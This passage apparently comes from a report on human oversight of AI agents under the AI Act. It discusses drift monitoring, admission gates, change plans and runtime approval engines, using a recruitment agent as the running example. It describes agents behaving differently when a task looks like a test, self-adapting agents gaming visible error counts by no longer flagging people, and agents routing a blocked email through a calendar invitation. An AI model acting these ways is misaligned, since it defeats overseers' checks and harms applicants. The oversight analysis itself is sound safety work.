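- With probability at least p, it obeys every hard rule at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose a recruitment agent has ten soft rules, with p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. It may break one soft rule at a time. If it breaks two at once, it must be obeying at least nine again within three steps. A hard rule might forbid it from using any tool outside the assessed list. It must obey that rule throughout at least 99% of sessions.

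The framework also has a drift score. With the default weights that Bhardwaj and colleagues give, it is:

D = 0.6 × (weighted share of rules broken) + 0.4 × (difference between current and reference actions)

The second part uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the agent takes each type of action as often as in the reference period and 1 if the two periods have no actions in common. Suppose the recruitment agent used to read 210 applications and write 210 scores, and now also sends 200 rejections. The divergence is about 0.18, which adds only 0.07 to the drift score. In Bhardwaj's main experiment, average drift scores for ordinary conversations ranged from 0.073 to 0.154, so 200 rejections might not stand out, although the hard rule against unlisted tools would catch the first rejection.

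That experiment tested seven language models in 420 six-turn conversations about financial advice. In half of the conversations, the prompt included the contract's rules and monitoring was active. The paper's main result is that agents with a contract detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per conversation that agents without one missed. Bhardwaj compares this to a software test that reveals existing bugs.

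The data do not support that comparison. When the same evaluator checked the conversations without a contract, it found 0 to 0.3 soft violations per conversation. If the violations had been there all along, it should have found many more. Perhaps the added rules changed how the models answered, or the evaluation differed between the two groups. Bhardwaj and colleagues caution in the follow-up paper that the baseline detects almost no violations "by construction", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier description of a shared evaluator.

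The results for hard rules are more credible and more modest. Compliance rose from 83.8% to 88.2% for Mistral Large 3 and from 91.4% to 94.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the other five models showed no reliable difference. GPT-5.2 broke no hard rules in its 30 conversations with a contract, but that only supports a value of p of about 0.90 at 95% confidence. A provider would need 299 conversations without a violation to support a value of 0.99.

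Bhardwaj also models drift as a balance between a tendency to deviate, α, and a correcting force, γ. Average drift should eventually settle at α/γ. In twelve-turn conversations, GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns, then rose to 0.169 by the last turn. Bhardwaj interprets this as bounded drift, but the score was still rising at the end, so it doesn't show where drift would settle. The agents without a contract received no drift score, so the experiment cannot show that contracts reduced drift. The follow-up paper did not estimate α or γ either.

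None of these agents gained a tool, built up a memory over months or worked in recruitment. The evaluator also needs other software to turn the agent's text into facts it can check, such as whether a message contains personal data. By default, the software reports a soft violation but does not correct it.

An employer might use a second AI agent as the evaluator. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested pairs of agents on retail and financial tasks and judged the results with ordinary code. In 6,000 tasks where both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. One agent passed its work to the other, which may explain some of the overlap, but the researchers found strong overlap between agents that worked separately too. When the second agent used a different model, the 90% figure fell to between 74% and 79%. A monitor built on the same model as the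 recruitment agent may therefore miss that agent's mistakes.

### When behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

All these comparisons assume that the baseline represents normal behaviour. But a model's output sometimes describes the task as a possible test, and the model may behave differently when it treats a task that way than when it treats it as real work.

This could mislead an employer in two ways. If the agent always behaved differently in live use, the first live comparison would appear to show drift even though nothing had changed. More seriously, the agent might keep passing the monthly test while its treatment of real applicants got worse.

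A model that voices this suspicion does not necessarily change its behaviour, and an ordinary pile of CVs may arouse little suspicion. But the objection does not depend on suspicion alone, because test applications may also be tidier than real ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their reliability certificates to the tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents they tested, and a model upgrade makes a certificate invalid.

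A provider can reduce the problem by building a second baseline from the first weeks of live use, while people check every result so that faults present from the start are not treated as normal. The provider can then compare later live runs with this baseline and investigate any gap between live runs and tests. Checking inventories and permissions avoids the problem altogether, because an agent's tools are the same even if the model behaves differently when a run looks like a test.

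### What an alert must change

An alert in an IT department's log does not help the recruiter who approves an agent's shortlists. To change how the agent is overseen, the alert has to describe the new capability in words a reviewer can use. "Tool definition mismatch on server 3" is accurate, but the recruiter needs to know that the agent can now email any text to any applicant, when this became possible, and that no current review covers it. The alert should go to the recruiter and to someone with the authority to change the agent. The provider also needs it, because the original assessment may no longer be valid.

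Meanwhile, the program should suspend the new capability or send each use of it to a suitable reviewer. Otherwise, the agent could send all 200 rejections before anyone reads the alert. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish between blocking an action before it happens and withholding its result afterwards. Only blocking works for an email, since the applicant already has the message by the time the tool returns its result.

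The program also needs a rule for whether to block or allow an action when the check itself fails, for example because it cannot reach the stored snapshot. For contact with applicants, blocking is safer because a delayed acknowledgement does little harm. Bhardwaj and colleagues also recommend recording such cases as "unevaluated". If the employer counted them as compliant, a broken monitor would make the agent look better.

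The employer can sometimes suspend only part of the agent, for example by turning off the email tool while scoring continues. After the search change, however, the employer should hold every affected shortlist until the agent has scored the missing applicants.

A statistical alert is harder to act on because there may be no new function to turn off. If scores for applicants with career breaks have fallen, the alert should give the old and new averages, the number of runs and a few applications for the recruiter to read. The employer can then restore the agent's memory from the last snapshot that passed the test and have a person review the affected scores. The employer should keep a copy of the sixty shortlists so that the provider can add them back in groups and find which ones lowered the scores.

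## Approving changes before they take effect

A program that compares an agent with the version that was assessed may detect a newly added email tool only after the agent has used it. An admission gate keeps a proposed change out of live use until someone has tested it, worked out how people will oversee it, and approved the change and the oversight plan together.

### The steps of an admission gate

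An employer could run a gate like this:

1. Someone proposes the change in writing, stating what the agent could newly do, what permissions it needs and how people would oversee it.
2. A reviewer compares the proposal with the range of changes that the provider assessed in advance.
3. Testers try the change on a copy of the agent that cannot affect real people.
4. A person with the authority to refuse approves the change, rejects it or sends it back.
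5. The program records the proposal, the test results, the decision and the exact version approved. Only then does it switch the change on.
6. The administrator keeps the previous version, so that the employer can restore it if something goes wrong.

Suppose the HR department had submitted its free-text email tool to this approval step. The reviewer would find that the provider's file lists no tool for contacting applicants, and that the proposed tool could send rejections as well as the acknowledgements HR wants. HR could then ask the provider to assess the tool, or narrow the request. For example, the mail server could limit the agent to one acknowledgement per application, with fixed wording, sent only to the address the applicant gave.

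The two versions need different oversight paths:

| Part | Free-text email tool | Fixed acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every message | Any message the server refuses, plus a weekly sample |
| Reviewer | The recruiter for that vacancy | The recruiter for that vacancy |
| Information | The full text, the recipient and the state of the application | A list of applications and the acknowledgements sent |
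| Time | The server holds the message until the recruiter decides | One working day |
| Powers | Edit, send or delete the message, or switch off the tool | Write to the applicant, or switch off the tool |
| Record | The agent's draft, the final text, the name and the date | Every message sent or refused, and who checked it |

The employer could test the narrow version on an invented vacancy with 210 applications, which should produce exactly 210 acknowledgements. A few applications could contain text telling the agent to send an interview invitation, which the server should refuse to send. The testers should check that notice of the refusal reaches the recruiter, because if they test only the tool, they could approve a change without noticing that the oversight does not work. They should also rerun the provider's standard test applications to see whether the scores have changed.

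An administrator must not be able to connect a tool without approval. The employer can ensure this by withholding the agent's mail account until the approval is on record. Rolling back the change by switching off the tool does not recall sent messages. If the agent has saved notes about applicants' replies, the employer also has to restore its memory to its state before the change.

Even with the employer's approval, someone has to judge whether the fixed acknowledgement affects legal compliance, because it is still missing from the provider's file.

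### A gate for a self-improving credit agent

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, tested a gate of this kind in a simulation of agents that adapt themselves while processing credit applications. The agents may change only their harness, not the language model itself. The harness is the software around the model: its instructions, the logic of its tool calls and the way it combines ready-made functions. Akhtyamov justifies this restriction by arguing that a reviewer can read a harness change line by line, with its cause and test result attached, whereas nobody can break down the effects of retraining into separate, named changes.

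The experiment covers one check in the credit process. Each case matches a name with, for example, an official list or a critical news report, and includes a chain of company ownership. The agent must flag the case or clear it. Under the original rule, it flags a case if that type of match counts and the person's stake in the first company of the chain is at least 25%. Partway through, the supervisor's interpretation of the rule changes in one of three ways:

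- The ownership threshold rises to 30%, 40% or 50%.
- Some types of match no longer count.
- The threshold applies to the effective stake, which multiplies the stakes along the chain. Someone who owns 50% of a company that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 20% in the second company.

After each change, the old agent flags too many people. Akhtyamov simulated each change at three levels of severity, with ten runs per level, for a total of 90 runs of 23,000 cases each.

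A search program proposes the repairs. It first tries small edits, such as raising the threshold by five points or dropping one type of match. If three rounds bring no acceptable repair for a type of error, it tries replacing the whole check with another from a fixed library. The gate tests every proposal on past cases that carry the correct answers under the new rule. For the type of error the proposal is meant to fix, the gate calculates the net improvement:

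g = (b − c) / n

Here b is the number of errors the change fixes, c is the number it introduces, and n is the number of test cases in which that type of error is possible. The gate admits the change only if it meets both of these conditions:

- g − 1.96 × √((b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³) > 0, which means that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.
- Of all the cases the agent used to answer correctly, at most 0.5% become wrong.

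One rejected proposal shows why the gate needs the second condition. The program proposed that the agent stop counting matches with official lists. Among 4,561 cases that the agent should clear, this change removed 287 unnecessary flags and added four, so g was 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 6.9). But the agent would also have cleared people it should flag. Of 6,696 cases it had answered correctly, 864 (12.9%) would have become wrong, so the gate rejected the change. It later accepted a replacement check based on the effective stake, which cut unnecessary flags by 26.3 percentage points and made only 0.31% of the correct answers wrong.

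For comparison, Akhtyamov ran the same search without the gate, accepting any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. In the simulation, analysts review every flag but only 5% of cleared cases, so most wrongly cleared cases go undetected. A third version kept the gate but tested proposed changes against answers from the old rule.

| Arrangement | Changes proposed | Changes admitted | Harmful changes admitted | Runs ending with over 10% of flags missed |
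|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with answers from the new rule | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| No gate, only visible errors count | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 of 90 |
| Gate with answers from the old rule | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 90 |

The gate with new answers rejected 5,640 proposals because they brought no significant improvement and 1,665 because they broke too many correct answers. Without the gate, the agent often reduced unnecessary flags by no longer flagging people at all. In the middle version of the change to match types, the gated and ungated agents both ended with 2.0% unnecessary flags, but the ungated agent missed 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, while the gated agent missed 1.8%.

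The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Akhtyamov calls a change harmful if it increases errors on a second set of past cases, but both sets come from the same simulated stream and follow the same rule, so a change that passes on one will nearly always pass on the other. The missed flags are better evidence because Akhtyamov measured them on later cases, but the size of the difference depends on the assumption that analysts check only 5% of cleared cases. When only the ownership threshold changed, the agent without a gate did about as well as the one with it, though it missed slightly more flags at the highest threshold.

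Testing against the old answers failed completely. It rejected even the exactly correct repair 470 times. A person therefore has to write down the new rule before the gate can accept a good change. A similar problem could arise in recruitment. If the employer tested a fix for unfair scores against its recruiters' past shortlists, and those shortlists were also unfair to people with career breaks, the gate might reject the fix because its results differed from the shortlists.

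The gate can also be too strict. In the most severe version of the change to effective stakes, it rejected the correct repair 24 times because random errors in the simulation had pushed the share of newly wrong answers above the 0.5% limit. Five of the ten runs never recovered at that limit, but all ten recovered when it was 1%. No harmful change got through at either limit, so the experiment does not show how much protection an employer loses by raising the limit.

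The experiment used an agent that followed fixed rules with a 2% random error rate, rather than a language model, and the library always contained the right replacement. The results therefore concern how well the gate selects among a small set of edits. A language model that rewrites its own instructions could propose changes outside any prepared list, and Akhtyamov names this case as the next experiment. The study did not simulate human approval, so the gate activated every change that passed.

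### The legal argument for the credit gate

Akhtyamov maps this design to the AI Act's exemption for pre-determined changes. Because the permitted edits, the library and the admission rule are fixed, a provider can describe in the technical documentation, before release, every version the agent could reach. This description is far more specific than a statement that the agent "may adapt to new rules".

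Akhtyamov calls the mapping a design argument and not a compliance opinion. No regulator has examined it, and several of its steps remain untested:

- The exemption covers systems that "continue to learn", and no court has decided whether changing the harness around a fixed model counts as learning.
- A regulator might accept a description of the permitted range, or might insist that the provider assess each version in it.
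- The new interpretation arrives after release. The provider can list the possible edits in advance, but not the rule that will later decide which of them is correct.
- The simulated data contain no protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnic origin, so the study says nothing about whether an admitted change discriminates.
- The simulated check looks for risky owners and does not estimate whether anyone will repay a loan. It is high-risk only if it forms part of a system that does.

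The design is more useful for preparing evidence than for proving an exemption. Each decision goes into a log in which every record contains a fingerprint of the one before, so deleting or reordering a record breaks the chain. An authority could see which changes the company rejected as well as those it made. But the design would not help an employer add an email tool, because a new tool lies outside the fixed library. Akhtyamov accepts that such work still needs engineers.

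### Change plans for medical software

Regulators of medical devices already approve some future changes in advance. Under a US law of December 2022, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that the agency reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

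- The description of modifications lists each planned change, says whether it happens automatically and whether it applies to all devices or only some, and gives the expected frequency of updates.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users. It fixes the pass mark for each change beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of all of them.

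The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. These may improve accuracy, add compatible equipment or adapt the device to a group of patients, but they must stay within the device's intended use. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests clear boundaries on how far the software may change. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA also asks in its guidance whether there is a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

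A manufacturer that departs from its plan can break the law. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company makes exactly the change to its ventilator software that it had planned, but it needs a new application because it has to use a different standard than planned for deciding which answers are correct.

Another example more closely resembles an agent with unexpected abilities. A manufacturer retrains hospital monitoring software to detect more patients who are becoming unstable. The new version turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but its plan contains no method for testing predictions, so it must submit a new application. Likewise, a manufacturer cannot use its existing plan to add collapsed lung detection to software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays, even if the new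 function is just as accurate.

A provider of recruitment software could borrow much of this. The fixed acknowledgement is specific and easy to test, so it would fit in a plan. The shortlist memory could also fit, as a change that happens automatically and differs between employers, if the plan limits how far scores may move and the provider tests whether they stay within that limit. "The agent may gain communication tools" would not fit, because nobody could write a test for every tool it covers.

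This approach transfers less well to an agent with a broad goal. The monitoring example depends on a manufacturer noticing a new ability and wanting to advertise it, but an agent can use a new combination of tools without anyone noticing or advertising it. The medical examples also have measurable pass marks, such as the share of unstable patients detected, while the many things an office agent might do have no common measure. Finally, the FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas the provider of a recruitment agent carries out its own conformity assessment under the AI Act. That provider could write a permissive plan, and an authority might not look at it for years.

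### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that setting limits in advance can count as human oversight, not just as preparation for it. Their first premise, described earlier, is that neither reviewing every action nor watching overall patterns suits an agent.

Baum and colleagues' next premise is that many of the reasons that matter do not show up in any single action. In their example, an agent manages a professor's calendar and declines meetings when the slot is taken or the request seems minor. Each refusal is sensible, but over a week most of them fall on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Baum and colleagues call the professor's commitment to her students a distal reason, one that is remote from any particular refusal but should shape them all.

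A human assistant would learn about this commitment through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent has no reliable way of learning it, so the professor has to state it before the agent starts. They cite evidence that language models handle neatly written ethical examples well but struggle to find the morally relevant facts in cluttered ones. Since nobody can state all their commitments at once, she also has to inspect what the agent did and revise the statement.

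This written statement, the "normative agenda", sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it must consider and the conditions for handing a matter to a person. Training, restrictions inside the agent and outside controls such as permissions must make the agent follow the agenda while it runs. The recruitment agent's agenda might include the rules that career breaks do not count against anyone and that the agent must stop if any application lacks a score.

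Baum and colleagues say the software must be able to express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, let people compare the agent's conduct with those reasons, and pass revisions on to the agent quickly. They connect these requirements to Article 14(4) of the AI Act. Comparing conduct with the agenda corresponds to monitoring the system and noticing unexpected performance, which for an agent may mean a pattern across many actions. Expressing the agenda as reasons helps people interpret the output. The ability to revise the agenda, together with outside controls, supports the powers to override and stop the system.

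The link to monitoring is convincing, but the link to interpretation is weaker, because a recruiter can know all the reasons in the agenda and still not know what a score of 70 means. Revising the agenda also cannot stop an email already on its way. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people need to be able to intervene in such cases, and they present advance limits as an addition to such intervention. Their account therefore supports requiring approval before changes take effect, but not removing the stop button.

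They do not settle who must write the agenda, but they assume that the deployer does so under its Article 26 duties, while the provider supplies software that can apply it. They also do not settle whether writing an agenda could itself be a substantial modification that turns the deployer into the provider. Their account of responsibility covers a single person overseeing the agent, and they say it would need further work to cover institutions or several people sharing the task. An employer's recruitment agent usually involves both an institution and shared oversight.

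One objection is that nobody can set limits for capabilities they have not imagined. Baum and colleagues answer that the agenda only has to be explicit and open to revision, not complete. The professor finds what she forgot during inspection and adds it for the next round. This works for the declined meetings, because she can still see the students the following week. It works poorly for 200 applicants who have already received rejections, because the revision protects only later applicants.

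A better approach is to base limits on results that somebody already cares about, so that nobody has to imagine the cause. "Stop if any application lacks a score" would catch the search tool's cap of fifty results, even if nobody had expected a supplier to introduce one, as long as the program counts the applications directly in the database. "No message leaves the company except the fixed acknowledgement" covers both the email tool and a calendar invitation with a personnel file in its notes, if every outgoing message passes through a server that enforces the rule. These limits still fail when nobody has considered that kind of harm, or when no program can recognise it.

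Writing good limits also takes skill. When ordinary users wrote standing rules in Yan's experiment, most of the rules only postponed the decision. Baum and colleagues also warn that written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control without changing what the agent does. They conclude that companies should postpone using a high-risk agent if effective oversight needs advance limits and current software can't support them properly. They believe today's agents generally fall short of this standard. In their view, whether using one anyway would also breach Article 14 depends on the case.

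### Delay

An agent may keep making mistakes while a correction waits for approval. In the middle version of Akhtyamov's threshold change, an agent that never adapted made about 14 extra errors per 100 cases. The gated agent repaired itself after 82 extra errors in total, compared with 295 for a simulated engineer who was assumed to need 2,000 cases to respond. The gated agent's figure includes no wait for human approval. If a person took another 500 cases to approve the repair, the agent would make about 72 more errors, nearly doubling the total.

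Delaying approval of the email tool does little harm, because recruiters can acknowledge applications themselves. An employer could therefore require approval before an agent gains any new power, but let urgent restrictions, such as switching off a tool, take effect at once and review them afterwards. Restrictions can also do harm, though. The agents that Yu and colleagues studied became worse at simple requests partly because they had added too many checks.

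In the same study, Yu and colleagues gave the program that rewrites the agent's workflow reminders of the behaviour that had worked before. With GPT-5.1, the success rate on difficult requests was 33.4% with the reminders and 23.9% without them, and results on simple requests also improved. Although the reminders only guided the rewriting and did not block any changes, the result suggests that protecting old abilities need not hold back new ones.

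### Changes that never reach the gate

An approval gate checks only the changes that someone submits. The company that limited the search to fifty applications did not ask the employer for approval. A model supplier may also update its model while the harness stays the same, and Akhtyamov lists such updates as a failure that the credit gate does not prevent. The gate's log would still list the agent as approved and unchanged, even though the agent now behaves differently.

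An employer that pins a model or software package to a specific version can review the supplier's updates before they take effect. If a remote service offers only its latest version, the employer has to rely on detecting changes after they happen and on a contract that requires the supplier to give notice.

### Separate approvals that combine badly

Suppose that in March the employer approves a tool that sends a fixed acknowledgement, because the tool cannot send a rejection. In June, it approves a second tool that lets the agent correct dates and job titles in HR's document templates. Each change passes its tests. But the acknowledgement is one of those templates, so the agent can now rewrite it as a rejection and send it with the first tool.

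A reviewer could catch this by checking whether each new permission undermines the assumptions behind earlier approvals. The March record should include the reason the tool is safe, which is that the agent cannot edit the message. A proposal to let the agent edit templates would then conflict with a written condition that nobody has to remember. The FDA's impact assessment has a similar purpose, but it covers a short list of changes that the manufacturer planned together, whereas an agent's tools may come from departments that do not coordinate. Akhtyamov's experiment did not test interacting changes.

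Small losses can also add up. The credit gate compares each proposal with the agent currently in use, and lets up to 0.5% of that agent's correct answers become wrong. After ten such changes, the agent could get wrong almost 5% of the answers the original got right, although every change met the limit. No run with the gate admitted more than four changes, so losses had little chance to accumulate. The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the original and the version before it. An employer that did the same would notice the accumulated loss, but it would have to keep the original agent working, which may be impossible once a supplier withdraws the old model.

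## Deciding during a task when a person must step in

A recruitment agent can leak personal data by reading applications and then emailing their contents to an outsider, even if the employer has approved each tool separately. Whether that email needs a person's approval depends on the agent's earlier steps, so a program has to decide while the agent is running.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Article 14 of the AI Act. A consent screen at the start of a task does not let people interrupt the system, so they need a control point that can stop an individual tool call during the task.

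### Rules that take the path into account

Kaptein and colleagues offer the most general description of such a control point. They write an agent's execution path as P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), where each step has a type, an input and an output. A policy is a function that scores the next action before it happens:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. Pᵢ is the path up to step i, and s* is the action the agent proposes next. Σ is the organisation's state, a shared record of facts such as which agents have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that carrying out s* would violate policy j.

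One of their examples is a policy for preventing data leaks. Each data source has a sensitivity level. If s* sends anything outside the company, the policy returns the highest level the agent has read so far, divided by the maximum level. Otherwise it returns 0. For example, if job applications have level 3 and the maximum is 4, an outside email scores 0.75 once the agent has read an application. It scores 0 if the agent has read only the public job advertisement, which has level 0.

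A policy engine intercepts each proposed action and combines the scores of all m policies:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₘ)

If the policies are independent, v is the chance of violating at least one of them. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, so together they may stop an action that none would stop alone. Kaptein and colleagues warn about this effect. The formula also overstates the risk if all ten scores depend on the same fact.

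Depending on v, the engine lets the action pass, blocks it and ends the task, or steers the agent, for example by pausing until a person decides. The organisation sets the thresholds so as to get as much useful work as possible within a risk budget B:

maximise E[Σ u] subject to E[Σ v_T] ≤ B

In this formula, Σ is the sum over all tasks, u is the value of a task, and v_T is the combined score at the task's last step. A budget of 0.1 means the organisation accepts an average of 0.1 tasks in violation at any moment. The value term matters because an engine could otherwise meet any budget by blocking everything.

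Counting only the last step's score is a weakness. Suppose the agent emails 200 applicants and then saves a summary on the company's own server. The leak policy returns 0 for the summary, so the task adds nothing to the total. A policy may take the whole path into account, as Kaptein and colleagues could point out, but this one looks back only when the next action sends data outside. An employer would do better to count the highest score in each run.

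The paper reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops an engine of this kind. The framework is still useful for comparing what different controls can and cannot do.

### Why permissions and prompts are not enough

Ordinary access control is a special case of the policy function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of allowed actions and 1 if it is not, regardless of the path, the input and the state of the organisation. It does enforce limits on the agent, but it gives the same answer for an action before and after the agent has read the applications.

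A prompt does not correspond to any policy function. An instruction such as "never email applicants without approval" makes the model less likely to propose an unapproved email but cannot block one.

With a path rule, the employer can require that no applicant learns the outcome before a recruiter has approved the final shortlist for that vacancy. Access control cannot express this requirement, because an email announcing the outcome is allowed only after that approval.

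*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for such engines, gives a sample rule that blocks any email to an outside address after the agent has read personal data. The engine must treat data of unknown sensitivity as the most sensitive kind, so it handles data from a newly connected source strictly until somebody classifies it.

Errico's sample rule suits an office assistant that only sometimes handles personal data. The recruitment agent reads applications, which contain personal data, in almost every run, so the rule would stop almost every email. If the employer held those emails for approval instead, the recruiter would again have to read 300 a day, more than one person can review well. A better rule lets the fixed acknowledgement through and holds every other message to an applicant for approval.

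### Three actions by the recruitment agent

Suppose the provider has assessed the recruitment agent with an email tool and a calendar tool, and the employer runs a policy engine. Before the recruiter has approved the shortlist, the agent proposes three actions:

| Proposed action | What the engine finds | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| Email a rejection to applicant 37 | Free text to an outsider, after reading personal data, with no approved shortlist | Holds the email for the recruiter named for this vacancy |
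| Put "Draft shortlist ready" in the recruiter's calendar | A registered tool, fixed wording and no outside guests | Lets it pass and logs it |
| Call a reference-checking tool that appeared on an outside server overnight | No such tool in the registered workflow | Holds the call for the person who approves changes |

The calendar notice passes because of what it does. The engine should treat a calendar invitation to applicant 37 like any other outside message.

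The default hold protects the employer even if nobody noticed the new tool. Kaptein and colleagues have the engine compare the agent's definition with a stored fingerprint when a task starts, but a tool can appear later or on a server that the fingerprint does not cover. The hold stops such a tool at its first call. The person who receives the request should then put the tool through the admission gate, because allowing one call does not show that the tool is safe for regular use.

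For the email, the recruiter's screen should show:

- the full text, the recipient and the state of the application
- the steps that led to the email, in plain words, such as "read 210 applications, scored 210, drafted a shortlist of ten"
- the rule that stopped it, "no approved shortlist for this vacancy"
- any other work that is waiting for the answer
- what approval would cover, in this case one message to one person

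The last item addresses a criticism in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a bare question such as "allow this action?" does not show people what authority they are lending to the agent.

Errico specifies a signed log entry for every action, whether or not the engine allows it. The entry for the rejection email would contain its text, recipient and time, the agent's earlier steps, and the accounts and people on whose behalf the agent acted. It would also record the engine's decision and reason, the recruiter's name and answer, and whether the email left the company. Kaptein and colleagues would add the version of the policy in force. They also require policies to be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same information gets the same score.

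If the recruiter never answers, Errico recommends that the engine refuse the action after a time limit. Applicant 37 then hears nothing for a while, which is better than a rejection that no person decided on.

### Who decides, and when

The employer has to choose who may decide on each kind of action, and whether they decide before or after it happens. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to sort agents' actions by impact and reversibility into those the agent takes alone, those it notifies a person about, and those that need approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule, under which the agent must ask a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit.

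These criteria are not equally easy to apply. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes reversibility, which is a property of the action, from the need for approval, which is a design choice. Requiring a more senior approver for a rejection email does not make the email easier to undo. The agent's chance of success is an estimate that may be wrong.

For the recruitment agent, a sensible division might be:

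- The calendar notice runs without review.
- The fixed acknowledgement runs, and the recruiter checks a sample each week.
- A rejection waits for the recruiter.
- A message about an applicant's disability waits for the HR specialist who arranges adjustments.

Approval should also be specific to the approver's role. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) requires each approval to record the kind of decision, the approver's role and the exact version of the item. Under its rules, an approval does not carry over to other items unless a policy explicitly permits that. For example, a recruiter's approval of a shortlist covers who should be on it but does not authorise the wording of 200 rejections.

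Some systems pass requests to another AI model instead of a person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows the engine to escalate to a human, an agent with more authority or an outside workflow. *AuthorityLens* (2026) found that in two modes of the coding agent Codex, 279 of the 597 outcomes it could achieve required a second decision-maker. That was the user in one mode and a language model in the other. A log that records only "reviewed" would not show whether a person or a model made the decision.

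Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. A model can reduce how many requests reach the recruiter, but it cannot replace the recruiter where the provider's risk analysis calls for a human decision.

### Holding only the steps that depend on the answer

Errico proposes that when an action is held for review, only the steps that depend on it should wait. Stopping the whole agent for every question would waste time and put pressure on reviewers to answer quickly. Suppose the agent tries to email applicant 37 to ask for a missing certificate, and the engine holds the email. The agent can go on scoring the other 209 applicants, but it has to wait to score applicant 37, because it might otherwise mark them down for not answering a request that nobody had sent. The shortlist also has to wait, because it needs every score.

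*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes how software can hold an action until a person approves it. The software saves the complete call and gives the agent a reference number, and the agent moves on to other tasks. After approval, the software resumes from the saved point with the same inputs. Errico also limits how many actions can be on hold in one session. Beyond that limit the engine refuses further actions, so the queue would not keep growing while a recruiter is away for an afternoon.

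Dependencies between steps are difficult to establish. A program can detect that a score uses a certificate, but everything in the prompt can influence what the model produces next, including the message that an email is on hold. If any such influence counts as a dependency, every later step depends on the step on hold, and the agent would have to stop.

An agent that keeps working while its email is on hold may also find another way to send the message, such as putting the same words in a calendar invitation. *Agent-First Tool API* presents the freedom to plan alternative actions as a benefit, but Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. The hold should therefore cover every message to applicant 37, whichever tool the agent uses.

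### Whether the answer controls the action

All of this assumes that "reject" stops an action and "approve" lets it happen. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested that assumption by checking what changed in the affected systems. They gave three current models, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, 100 retail cases each, once with an approval and once with a rejection. None of the 300 rejected actions took place. Seven of the 300 approved actions were not completed, in some cases because the model asked again about something the person had already approved.

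The software around the models was less reliable. Deng and colleagues replayed public workflows built with n8n, a popular automation program, and could fairly compare approval with rejection in 59 of them. Four carried out the action after the person chose "reject". Three never checked the person's answer, and they sent a customer reply, queued a video and published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch but recorded the item as approved. All four had a visible approval step, so a check that only looked for that step would have passed them.

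Pausing and resuming also caused errors. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, failed to resume 336 of 672 approved actions in tests that combined a pause with parallel or branching steps. Google's toolkit dropped one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in a single reply. These failures leave work undone, which is usually safer than unwanted action, but they matter if the approved step was meant to correct an earlier mistake.

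Outdated approvals are more dangerous. In a banking test with the toolkit Agno, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the transfer still went ahead in all four such cases with each of the three models. The recruiter could face the same problem if they approve a rejection email and then shortlist the applicant before it is sent. An engine that stores only the approval would still send the email.

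Deng and colleagues deliberately chose risky cases, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often deployed systems fail. Their results still show that an employer should test both buttons and check the mail server's records for the result.

A rule can also make an approval too broad. One of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies stops an outside action only if the path contains no human approval. Read literally, that policy would let one approved email release the next 199. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement in which a separate program, the adapter, holds the only password for the outside system. Before it acts, the adapter checks that the approval covers this exact item, was given under the right policy version and belongs to the path the agent actually took. It can use each decision only once per transaction, and the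 record preserves the evidence the reviewer saw.

This would stop the other 199 emails, because each has a different recipient. It might not stop the outdated rejection, because the text is still the one the recruiter approved and none of the adapter's conditions expressly requires checking whether the shortlist has changed since the approval. The employer would have to add that check. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded cases from code review, translation and writing assistance, which shows that systems can keep such records. They did not compare the design with an approval system in live use.

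### Evidence for each action

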